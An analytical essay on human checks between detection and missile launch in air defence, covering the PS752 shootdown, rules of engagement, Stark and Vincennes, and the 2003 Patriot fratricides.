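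The alert added pressure, but it also added a human check. From about 04:00, the military had to approve every departure from the airport so that the air defences would not mistake an airliner for an attacker. Flight 752 received clearance to start its engines at 05:55, less than 20 minutes before the first missile launch. The Government of Canada's team could not establish whether anyone passed the flight's details to the launcher.

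The launcher was a Tor-M1, a short-range system that carries its own radars and missiles on one vehicle. It had reached its position west of Tehran around midnight. According to the Iranian board, the crew moved it 100 metres at 04:54, after which its direction display was wrong by 105 degrees. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization had put the error at 107 degrees in its July 2020 *Factual Report*.

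The bearings in that earlier report allow a rough check. The target appeared on the operator's screen at 250 degrees, to his west-southwest, flying a course of 52 degrees, or roughly northeast, as if coming from the direction of Iraq. Subtracting the 107-degree error gives a bearing of 143 degrees and a course of 305. The target was actually to the southeast and flying northwest, as an airliner climbing away from the airport would be.

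Missile experts told the Canadian team that the false direction should not have affected the aircraft's speed or rate of climb on the display. A climbing airliner should look different from an incoming cruise missile, although the team did not know how precisely this launcher showed height. The operator may also have been unable to query the airliner's transponder, because Russian identification equipment and civilian transponders can use different radio bands.

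The sequence took less than five minutes. The times below are local and come largely from Iran's reports.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the target and, in the Canadian team's view, probably takes it for a cruise missile |
| 06:14:19 | The operator reports the target to a coordination centre, according to Iran, but the message does not get through |
| 06:14:39 | With no reply, the operator fires the first missile |
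| 06:14:56 | The cockpit voice recorder picks up a sound like a detonation |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the target and 20 seconds after his reported message. Guard Corps procedure required him to contact the coordination centre to verify the target and get approval to fire. In American terms he was under centralised control, so without a reply he was not allowed to fire. The Government of Canada's team thought it likely that the alert had moved authority to fire to a lower level of command than usual, as most militaries allow when the threat rises, but very unlikely that the operator himself had it. Evidently the launcher could fire without approval, so the requirement was a rule that he could break.

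An American battery would not be treated as cut off because of one undelivered message. If every channel had failed, however, American doctrine would have let the unit's commander decide alone. At weapons tight, a commander who trusted the incorrect hostile label could then have fired within his orders, so the label would have been just as dangerous.

The missile experts thought that the operator could probably also have kept the second missile from hitting after launching it, by cutting off its radar guidance. He launched the two missiles half a minute apart. A Tor-M1 normally has a crew of three or four, including a vehicle commander, but Iran has not explained what the others were doing.

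### Where the two reports disagree

Both reports attribute the launch to an operator who mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without approval. They disagree about how far his superiors were at fault. The Iranian board described a chain of errors by the operator. The Government of Canada's team concluded that the command level directly above him had very likely missed several chances to notice the misalignment and remove him from duty. The July 2020 report by Iran's Civil Aviation Organization partly supports this view, because it accepts that other planned measures could have contained the alignment error.

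Any chance to catch the error before flight 752 departed depended on whether the launcher's radar was on. Four airliners left the airport between the reported move at 04:54 and flight 752's departure at 06:12, the last of them at 05:39. The Iranian board said the launcher was on standby until 06:07. If standby meant that the radar was off, the crew tracked none of those four flights, flight 752 was the first departure to appear in the wrong place, and the crew's superiors had no earlier mismatch to notice. The Canadian team thought the launcher was probably operating throughout, which would have given at least four chances to catch the error. It would be odd to leave a launcher idle for over an hour on a night of maximum alert, which favours the Canadian view, but neither side has published proof.

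The Canadian team also doubted that a 100-metre move caused the misalignment, because such systems do not normally need realigning after such a short drive. If the crew had instead misaligned the system when they set up at midnight, the error had gone uncorrected for six hours, during which there were nine departures.

The Canadian team also could not confirm that the operator ever tried to report the target. A network failure should have affected other launchers too, and Iran has not said that any were affected. Hajizadeh had suggested either jamming or a clogged network. The team found no evidence of jamming and considered overload more likely, either of the radio links or of the staff answering them. If so, the high alert helped to disable the check on the operator, because it gave every unit more to report and the people who had to approve each shot could not keep up.

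The case against the operator's superiors also depends on the launcher having been part of a connected defence, in which a command post compared its tracks with those of other units. The Government of Canada's team called this arrangement standard military practice, but could not determine whether the launcher belonged to a larger battery. Janes described another Iranian Tor-M1, seen near Asaluyeh in October 2019, that appeared from satellite imagery to be operating independently. If the launcher near Tehran was also on its own, its crew could not compare tracks with a neighbouring crew, and only the coordination centre could have told them that their display was wrong.

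## Rules of engagement as graded permissions

A commander who orders weapons free cannot permit a shot that the rules of engagement forbid, because the status applies only "in accordance with" those rules. The US Air Force lists three tools for managing an air defence battle: the warning condition, the weapons control status and fire control orders. Whoever uses them must stay within the rules of engagement, and so must a base commander defending only his own airfield.

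The rules also define what makes a target hostile. Under weapons tight, one battery may have to wait until an aircraft threatens somebody, while another may be allowed to fire as soon as it identifies the aircraft as the enemy's.

### Conduct and identity

The standing rules of engagement for American forces are in Instruction 3121.01B, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy in response to a freedom of information request. The instruction still seems to be in force. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, summarizes it as the basis of the subject, and the US Air Force cited it in April 2025.

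Three of its definitions determine when a unit may fire:

- A hostile act is "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has chosen to protect. Force used directly to obstruct the forces' mission also counts.
- Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these, or the threat of force to obstruct the mission.
- A declared hostile force is any civilian, paramilitary or military force, or any terrorist group, that the appropriate US authority has declared hostile.

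A unit may respond to a hostile act or hostile intent regardless of who is responsible, but only while the conduct continues, and it should give a warning first if time and circumstances permit. Once a force has been declared hostile, American units may attack it based on its identity alone and "need not observe a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent" first.

Suppose the battery from the earlier examples is at weapons tight and detects a fighter 30 km away, flying at 250 metres per second. The last useful launch is again 90 seconds after detection. After 20 seconds the crew recognises the fighter as belonging to a country called Orange. If Orange's air force is a declared hostile force, the crew may fire. That takes 10 more seconds, so the launch comes at 30 seconds, with 60 seconds of slack. If it is not, the crew has to wait for the pilot to do something threatening. Say he locks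 his fire-control radar onto the battery at 60 seconds, and the crew takes 10 seconds to conclude that an attack is coming and 10 to fire. The launch then comes at 80 seconds, with 10 seconds of slack.

The declaration therefore removes a human check, the crew's judgement of what a particular pilot means to do. Instead, someone in authority has made one decision in advance about every aircraft in Orange's air force. The Department of Defense blacked out the paragraph on who may make that decision. The declaration also makes misidentification more dangerous, because a crew that mistakes an airliner for one of Orange's fighters may fire even if the airliner does nothing that looks threatening.

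Conduct can also be hard to judge. An attack can be "imminent" under the standing rules without being "immediate or instantaneous", and people at any level may decide whether one is imminent from the facts they know at the time. A crew can therefore follow the rules and still be wrong. Under the same rules, commanders should consider, before firing on an aircraft in self-defence, whether it might be civilian, lost, in distress, hijacked or carrying a defector. They should also have a fighter inspect an unidentified aircraft when feasible.

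The Department of Defense blacked out its examples of hostile intent in the air, but the unofficial *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) gives some. It requires evidence of both capability and intention, and lists actions that may show hostile intent depending on the circumstances. These include flying an attack profile, closing to within weapon range, illuminating a unit with radar, and failing to respond to queries or warnings. An airliner whose route passes over a warship will close to within weapon range, and it will also fail to respond if its pilots are not listening on the right frequency.

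### How commanders loosen and tighten the rules

Commanders adapt the standing rules to an operation with "supplemental measures", numbered instructions that grant or limit a particular use of force. The number shows who controls the measure. Those from 001 to 099 need the approval of the Secretary of Defense. Combatant commanders, the senior officers responsible for a region or function, control those from 100 to 199 unless the Secretary withholds them. Subordinate commanders may use most of the rest unless a superior forbids it. This last class includes a group of air defence measures whose wording the Department of Defense blacked out.

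A commander who lacks a permission he needs sends a numbered request up the chain of command. In one of the Department's sample messages, a task force troubled by crime asks for authority to use pepper spray to protect its people and buildings. The higher commander answers with a numbered authorisation.

Rules of engagement are easier to tighten than to loosen. Commanders at every level may restrict rules that the Secretary has approved, but they may not exceed them, and they must report any restriction to him as soon as they can. By contrast, a subordinate may raise an air defence warning but not lower it. In a sudden crisis, a crew may therefore be at warning red well before anyone gives it new permission to fire.

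If the rules do not mention an action, the default determines whether a commander may take it. The American standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a measure restricts it or a superior has reserved it. Cole and colleagues adopt the opposite default in the Sanremo handbook, where commanders must assume that they have no authority beyond self-defence for an action the rules do not mention. Two allied units with different defaults could therefore receive the same list of measures and draw opposite conclusions about an action it leaves out.

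The Sanremo handbook, drafted by four officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, provides an unclassified set of rules that any country can use, because real ones are usually secret. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is another public guide with this purpose. The Sanremo handbook groups its rules into numbered series, one for each kind of activity. Drafters must always choose rules from certain series, such as those on self-defence and warnings, and they add others to suit the mission. A superior may also "retain" a rule, which then stays inactive until the superior activates it for a single case or for a stated period, area or mission.

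### A menu with some short ladders

Cole and colleagues call their catalogue a menu, which is mostly accurate, but some series contain rules ordered by how much they permit. Two of the rules on protected zones permit deadly force against specified units that enter an area without permission. The stricter one requires the defending force to warn the intruders to leave first. Moving to the looser rule removes that warning and the time needed to obey it, so the person who loses the chance to intervene is, unusually, the intruding pilot. This is one of the clearest cases in the catalogue of a single step that tightens the coupling between detection and fire.

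Other series have no such order. For identifying a target, the drafters can require visual identification, visual identification plus other evidence, or any combination of 13 kinds of evidence, from transponder replies to the track's origin and behaviour. A rule that requires a transponder check and an electronic intercept is neither looser nor stricter than one that requires visual identification, because each would prevent some mistakes that the other would allow.

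The American sample messages show that some items can change while others stay the same. In the first, two fictional countries, Purple and Yellow, are fighting on their border. American forces must stay 50 nautical miles from both coasts and warn American merchant ships away. In the second, the fighting has died down, but a third country, Orange, may try to restart it. The commander cancels the 50-mile limit, keeps the instruction about merchant ships, and adds instructions to watch Orange's forces and warn off any that intrude. His ships may now go closer to the coast and to a possible enemy, but he still rules out armed force.

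Rules of engagement become harder to rank from tighter to looser as the number of permissions grows. Suppose a set of rules consists of *n* permissions, each of which a commander can switch on or off independently. One set is looser than another only if it permits everything the other does and something more. Among the 2ⁿ possible sets, 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs can be ranked this way. With three permissions, the eight sets form 28 pairs, of which 19 can be ranked. With ten permissions, there are 1,024 sets, and only about 11% of the pairs can be ranked. For the rest, which set is more permissive depends on the target and the situation.

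Independent items can also cancel each other's effects. One Sanremo rule permits fighters to engage hostile aircraft beyond visual range, but this permission is almost useless if the same set of rules requires pilots to identify targets by sight. Whoever relaxes the identification rule may not realise that doing so also allows long-range missile shots.

A change in the rules of engagement does not always change coupling, so an analyst has to look at the particular item. Declaring a force hostile removes a judgement, and dropping a required warning removes a step and some time. Permission to sail closer to a coast removes no check on firing, but it may bring the ship within range of more aircraft and so leave less time for those checks.

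### Stark and Vincennes

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf, 14 months apart, show that much can depend on how crews understand a permission they already have. American warships were there to protect shipping during the war between Iran and Iraq. The United States was at war with neither country, so its captains had to judge aircraft by their conduct.

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark tracked an approaching Iraqi warplane and twice asked the pilot by radio to identify himself. He did not answer, and then fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The crew never fired a weapon. Iraq called the attack a mistake.

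The US Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the rules of engagement were sufficient. They allowed the captain to warn the aircraft and, if the pilot ignored a timely warning, to defend the ship against hostile intent before it was hit. Sharp blamed the failure on the ship's readiness and leadership, and the Navy reprimanded the captain and the officer directing the ship's defence. Iraqi pilots often flew down the Gulf to attack Iranian shipping, and the crew seems to have assumed that this flight was no different.

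Captains in the Gulf then received revised rules. According to Admiral William Crowe, who was Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time of the second disaster, the revision clarified their authority to act on hostile intent. It stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at and that they had a clear responsibility to protect their ships and crews. If Sharp was right about the old rules, this was mainly a reminder of a permission Stark's captain already had. In September 1987 the United States also warned pilots that aircraft that failed to identify themselves when asked might be at risk from its ships.

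On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. When it did not answer several radio warnings, they shot it down with two missiles, about seven minutes after takeoff. All 290 people on board died.

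Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American investigation, compared what the crew remembered with what the ship's computers had recorded. The airliner had climbed steadily inside its air corridor, transmitting a civilian transponder code. But one operator had reported a code associated with F-14s, probably picked up from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and another had reported that the aircraft was descending. Most of the warnings went out on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive. Fogarty thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

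The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible air threat. For much of that time he was occupied with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and he was turning the ship hard to bring the other to bear. He told his superior that he intended to fire, and the superior agreed on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. The superior's approval was a second human check, but it relied on the same mistaken label. Fogarty judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had.

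Both crews were supposed to judge an aircraft by its conduct, but both seem to have relied heavily on what they believed about its identity. The aircraft that approached Stark was attacking, but it was Iraqi, and the crew did not expect Iraqi aircraft to attack American ships. The aircraft that approached Vincennes was behaving like an airliner, but the crew believed it was an F-14 and interpreted its approach and silence accordingly.

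### How much the change of emphasis explains

The re-emphasis after Stark probably accounts for only a small part of Rogers's decision. Let *p* be the probability, as the captain sees it, that the aircraft is about to attack. Let *A* be the harm of firing by mistake and *S* the harm of waiting by mistake. Waiting has the higher expected harm when *pS* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, so he should fire when

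*p* > *A*/(*A* + *S*)

If he weighs the two harms equally, the threshold is 50%. If Stark leads him to give twice as much weight to losing his own ship, it falls to 33%. This changes his decision only if *p* lies between 33% and 50%. A captain who has heard that an F-14 is descending towards him and ignoring warnings might put *p* at 90% and would fire under either threshold. If he had heard that the aircraft was climbing in an air corridor with a civilian code, he might have put *p* at 5% and held fire under either. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the misread data could matter far more than the change of emphasis.

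The behaviour of other ships supports this view. The frigate USS Sides, which was nearby and under the same rules, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that the aircraft did not threaten his ship. The comparison is imperfect because he was not in a gunfight and was assessing the danger to Sides rather than Vincennes. Fogarty also found that American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft about 150 times in the previous month without shooting any down.

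The calculation may understate the effect of the lesson of Stark because it treats *p* as fixed by the data, whereas a crew that expects an attack may misread the data. Fogarty's psychological explanation allows for this. But the crew had other reasons to expect an attack, including the gunfight itself and intelligence warnings about the 4 July holiday weekend, and nobody can now separate their effects from that of Stark.

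A different change to the rules may have contributed to the shootdown by helping to bring about the gunfight. In April 1988 the United States had extended its protection to neutral merchant ships that asked for help under attack. On the morning of 3 July, reports of Iranian gunboats near merchant ships drew Vincennes towards them. Without the gunfight, Rogers would have had more attention for the air picture and less reason to think that an aircraft from Bandar Abbas was coming to join in. The official account is least reliable about the gunfight, because the published investigation did not disclose that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during it. Crowe acknowledged this only in 1992.

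## Manual, semi-automatic and automatic engagement modes

The weapons control status and the rules of engagement govern when people may fire. The engagement mode is a switch on the weapon that determines whether an operator or the software starts the firing sequence. On the Patriot, an American missile system, nothing launches in semi-automatic mode unless an operator acts. In automatic mode, a missile launches unless an operator stops it, so the operator can veto a launch but no longer has to approve it.

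A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control van in which an officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles. The battalion, which controls up to six batteries, has a similar van, staffed by a tactical director and an assistant according to the US Army chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*. The US Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual for these crews, explains the engagement modes in detail. It predates the upgrades that let the Patriot engage ballistic missiles, so some of what it describes may have changed by 2003, when the system shot down two friendly aircraft.

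The Patriot has no manual engagement mode, because the computer ranks the targets even when a person fires. It does have a manual identification mode, set by a separate switch, in which people label each track as friendly, hostile or unknown. In automatic identification mode, the software labels the tracks.

### From radar track to firing queue

In automatic identification mode, the software scores each track and labels it according to the total. An aircraft gains points for behaving as a friend should, for example by flying in a safe corridor, and loses them for behaviour the crew has listed as hostile, such as jamming the radar. The software labels the aircraft a friend if the total is high enough, hostile if it is low enough, and unknown if it is in between. It recalculates the score every few seconds. A valid reply to an encrypted transponder challenge overrides the score and gives the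 aircraft the label "true friend".

The crew can switch between three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. The values are secret, but the same behaviour could presumably get an aircraft classified as unknown under one set and hostile under another. Switching from the first to the second would then expose more aircraft to fire at weapons tight, even though the weapons control status had not changed.

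The software then checks whether the status permits an engagement and whether the track threatens anything the battery is defending. It calculates how many seconds remain before the last launch that could protect the threatened site (the "last useful launch" in the earlier examples). It ranks tracks by the importance of the sites they threaten. Among tracks that threaten equally important sites, it puts the quickest interception first, unless one has less than ten seconds left.

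The software re-evaluates the queue every second, but the order on the operator's screen does not change until he presses a switch. A track number blinks to show that the displayed order is out of date.

### Who starts the launch

In semi-automatic mode, the operator picks a track, normally the one at the top of the queue, and presses a button to engage it. In automatic mode, the software launches once an interception is likely to succeed and the track has been in the queue for a minimum period, the "operator override time", which the battalion can set from zero to 30 seconds.

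The override time matters almost as much as the mode. Suppose the battery from the earlier examples is at weapons free, and an aircraft already within effective range becomes an unknown track 20 seconds after detection. A quick crew in semi-automatic mode can launch at 30 seconds. In automatic mode with the longest override time, 30 seconds, the launch comes at about 50 seconds, so the crew has longer to think. With an override time of zero, the launch comes at about 20 seconds, before the operator could react and veto it. If three such aircraft appear together, their 30-second override periods run at the same time, which leaves one operator ten seconds for each.

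If a target might pass behind a hill before the missile reaches it, the U.S. Army advises the operator to use his judgement and delay, but in automatic mode the software does not delay for this reason.

Just before launch, the software checks for an order to hold or cease fire and for a valid transponder reply, either of which blocks the engagement. If the equipment that challenges transponders is not working, the software skips the transponder check and continues.

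After launch, the crew can still destroy the missile in flight. One way is to switch off the radar's transmissions, but this destroys every missile the battery has in the air and loses every track. A crew that thinks it is under attack will be reluctant to do that.

Automatic mode can also remove the need for human approval at the battalion. Under centralised control, with both vans in automatic mode, the battalion's computer can choose a battery and order it to engage without any action by the tactical director, though he can intervene.

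The table combines the engagement mode with the weapons control status and the identification mode. It shows which tracks the software may engage without an operator starting the launch.

| Status | Semi-automatic | Automatic, software assigns labels | Automatic, people assign labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | None | None | None |
| Tight | None | Hostile tracks | Tracks that somebody has labelled hostile |
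| Free | None | Hostile and unknown tracks | Tracks that somebody has labelled hostile, and all unknown tracks |

Software can fire on an unknown track without further human action only when the battery is in automatic mode at weapons free. At weapons tight, the software can still go from detection to launch by itself if it also labels the track hostile.

The effect of switching between manual and automatic identification depends on the weapons control status. At weapons tight, manual identification adds a human check, because the software must wait for someone to call the track hostile. At weapons free, manual identification may make it easier to fire on an aircraft that nobody has examined, because every track starts as unknown and is already a permitted target unless it answers the encrypted challenge. Automatic identification might have recognised a friendly aircraft by its route. A commander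 who chose manual identification to be careful could therefore put more friendly pilots at risk.

The weapons control status limits the software more strictly than it limits the crew. At weapons hold, the software will not engage anything by itself, but an operator can still fire on a hostile track. The procedure does not require the computer to confirm that a higher headquarters gave the order. An operator can also relabel a friendly track as hostile and then engage it.

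The Army's advice on which mode to use seems to have changed. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that when the system entered service in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. In its 1987 manual, the Army preferred automatic mode because it expected future battles to be intense. Hawley traces automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. The Patriot inherited Safeguard's engagement logic but operates much lower, in airspace where tracks are more ambiguous.

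### Ships: Aegis and Phalanx

On a Patriot battery, one switch covers a whole class of engagement. The US Navy's Aegis system, which controls the weapons on cruisers such as Vincennes, lets a crew be more selective. The crew writes "doctrine statements", if-then rules that link a track's features to an action. An invented example is a rule to engage any track that is within 20 km, below 100 metres, approaching faster than 300 metres per second and not answering as a friend. The crew can activate this rule when it expects sea-skimming missiles and deactivate it when friendly aircraft are flying low.

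Paul Scharre describes four levels of control on Aegis. In manual mode, people carry out the engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the shot for them. A third mode, "Auto SM", automates more of the work but still requires a person to act before a missile launches. In "Auto-Special", the system can fire without further human action once a track matches an active rule. The human judgement then comes earlier, when the crew writes and activates the rule, much as it does when someone in authority declares a force hostile.

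Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that many warships carry as their last defence against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the final 1.5 km in five seconds, which is too little time to ask for approval to fire. In automatic mode the gun can search, track and fire by itself. USS Stark carried a Phalanx in 1987, but the crew had not set it to automatic, and it never fired at the two missiles that hit the ship. In February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx was in an automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips meant to confuse missiles. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit Missouri.

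### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the two men killed as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The ministry's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

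The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a new symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew challenged the track's transponder, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The target was actually an aircraft. Since every weapons control status permits self-defence, a stricter status would probably not have saved it.

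The software had made the mistake because its criteria were too broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just the kinds Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards the base. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. But the Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

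A working transponder would have prevented the misclassification. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. Had they known about it, they could have followed the procedure for aircraft with failed transponders. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributing cause, but a transponder without power would not have answered Mode 1 either, so how much the missing codes mattered depends on how the transponder failed.

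The battery also lacked the wider air picture, which the board thought would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, but the battery still had this indirect link, so it was not autonomous in the American sense of being cut off.

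Accounts differ on the crew's experience and how long it had to decide. The British board called the crew fully trained and put the time at about a minute. FlightGlobal, drawing on a US Central Command report, says the operators were newly trained, had less than a minute, and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two accounts of about a minute outweigh the one of ten seconds, though Hawley may have been counting only the final decision to fire. If the crew had a minute, it had time to question the label, and training explains the failure better than time pressure does.

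The engagement mode is also uncertain. The Ministry of Defence does not mention it, but says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person started the sequence. Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's habit of relying on automatic mode, and implies that batteries were using it then. The mode may not have mattered much in this case, because the crew believed the symbol was correct and would probably have approved the launch in semi-automatic mode and not stopped it in automatic mode.

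### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders in effect restored human approval of launches without changing the engagement mode. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers to standby, so the software could select a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April 2003 the system displayed a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries below him were in the automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

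The missile was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own radar for the final approach. It searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004) and died instantly.

The sequence of orders rests on Hawley's account. He was not there, but his team read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people at Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air defence school. The 1987 manual makes his version plausible. The software blocked an engagement when no launcher was available but re-evaluated the queue every second, so making a launcher available would remove the last obstacle. But the manual does not cover the standby arrangement of 2003, and the software had changed by then.

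Hawley's accounts differ on one point. In 2007 he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his fuller 2017 account, there was no object behind the track, and the aircraft became the target only after launch. If the later account is right, better aircraft identification would not have prevented the launch, because nobody was trying to identify that aircraft.

The standby arrangement merged commit authority with engagement authority, because the order to prepare the launchers was also the last human act before launch. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure, which researchers call mode confusion. Scharre describes a dedicated fire inhibit switch on Aegis that physically prevents a launch until somebody turns it. A crew has less reason to mistake turning that switch for preparation.

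Semi-automatic mode would have at least delayed this launch, because the director would have had to give a separate order to engage. He might have given it seconds later, since he believed a ballistic missile was coming. The delay would have helped only if the false track had disappeared or somebody had begun to doubt it.

The Army's board of inquiry thought he could have stopped the missile even after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this unfair. He argued that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

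The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded by requiring the batteries to get specific approval for every shot, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile hits. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

### How much to blame the automation

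The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published an unclassified summary. SpaceNews reported that the panel found the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with that of other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the panel, and its members were puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

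The panel also reviewed a third incident. Fox News reported that a Patriot wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a friendly radar in response, although the Patriot had not fired a missile. The panel nevertheless called the Patriot a substantial success because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

American batteries engaged those nine and the two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The Army found this rate unacceptable, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the mode was. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and the Patriots had hit them all, the same two mistakes would have produced a rate of about 2%. A better measure would be the number of mistakes per friendly flight within range, calculated separately for automatic and semi-automatic mode.

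Hawley's team began work in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss. Vane asked how a crew could become alert at the right time after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". The team concluded that the causes went back years. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators the rest without checking whether they could do it. Tests had repeatedly shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. After the 1991 Gulf War, when the Patriot seemed to have done well against Iraqi missiles, the Army had become more confident in the system while reducing its crews' training and experience.

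The training consisted largely of drills in carrying out set procedures quickly, and the Army judged crews ready for combat on that basis. They got little practice in deciding whether the computer was wrong. According to Hawley, the Army's board of inquiry concluded that crews with so little training should not operate such a deadly weapon.

Hawley concludes more broadly that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. On this view, the mode switch shows only whether the crew has to act, and training determines whether its action is a real check. The Tornado incident supports this idea, since the crew had to make a decision and apparently just accepted the computer's answer. Experiments on automation bias test it more directly.

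Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says an officer from the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. The story flatters him, but the British board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and automation.

His claim that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing needs qualifying. The 1987 manual describes several ways to limit the mode, including the override time, zones at weapons hold and orders to hold fire on a single track. He presumably means that crews could rarely use these controls well during an engagement. He also accepts that automatic mode is sometimes necessary. Operators who approved every shot would fall behind in a mass attack by ballistic missiles.

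### What the Army changed

The Army accepted that the system is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It added oversight of engagement decisions, included situations like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the computer's labels. It also tried a larger battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to run an engagement.

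According to Hawley, crews in a 2006 test of this command post and new software had attended their training events without reaching the required standard, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too common. The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of its operators than the current training standard provided. The request to release the software to units mostly omitted these problems.

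By 2017 the Army still had not substantially lengthened the training, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Operators in tests of later software continued to make mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

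## Whether each step removes a human check

The hypothesis is that each more permissive setting removes or shortens a human check between detection and launch. The table tests this on seven steps, each of which changes only one setting.

| Step | What happens to the human check | Does the hypothesis hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold to tight | For hostile tracks, the order from higher authority disappears | Yes, unless centralised control still requires approval |
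| Tight to free | The crew still decides, but with a lower standard of proof | Partly |
| White to red | Nothing, unless a standing procedure ties another setting to the warning | No |
| Centralised to decentralised control | Headquarters' approval becomes a veto | Partly |
| Decentralised control to cut-off operation | Headquarters' veto disappears | Yes |
| Conduct-based to identity-based rules | The judgement of intent moves earlier, from the crew to whoever declares the force hostile | Partly |
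| Semi-automatic to automatic | The operator's approval becomes a veto | Partly, or fully if the override time is too short to use |

Only two of these steps remove a check outright. One is cut-off operation, which usually results from a communications failure rather than an order. The other is moving from weapons hold to weapons tight, which changes little for a battery under centralised control because the crew must still ask headquarters before each shot. Decentralising control at weapons hold changes equally little, because hold still requires an order to fire. But if a commander makes both changes, the crew no longer needs headquarters' consent for each shot at a hostile track, and a table that changes one setting at a time does not show this combined effect.

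It is also unclear which mode of control is the starting point. The glossary of *JP 3-01*, the Joint Chiefs' air and missile defence manual, calls decentralised control "the normal mode", but the manual also makes centralised control normal against aircraft. Officers who go by the glossary might see approval of each shot as a check that a commander has added.

### Checks that move earlier

A person still makes a judgement when someone in authority declares a force hostile or an Aegis crew activates a rule, so it is debatable whether either step removes a human check.

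Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the system will perform. They quote an American delegation's argument, made at international talks on autonomous weapons, that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgement. The delegation added that automation can itself be a way to carry out human judgement.

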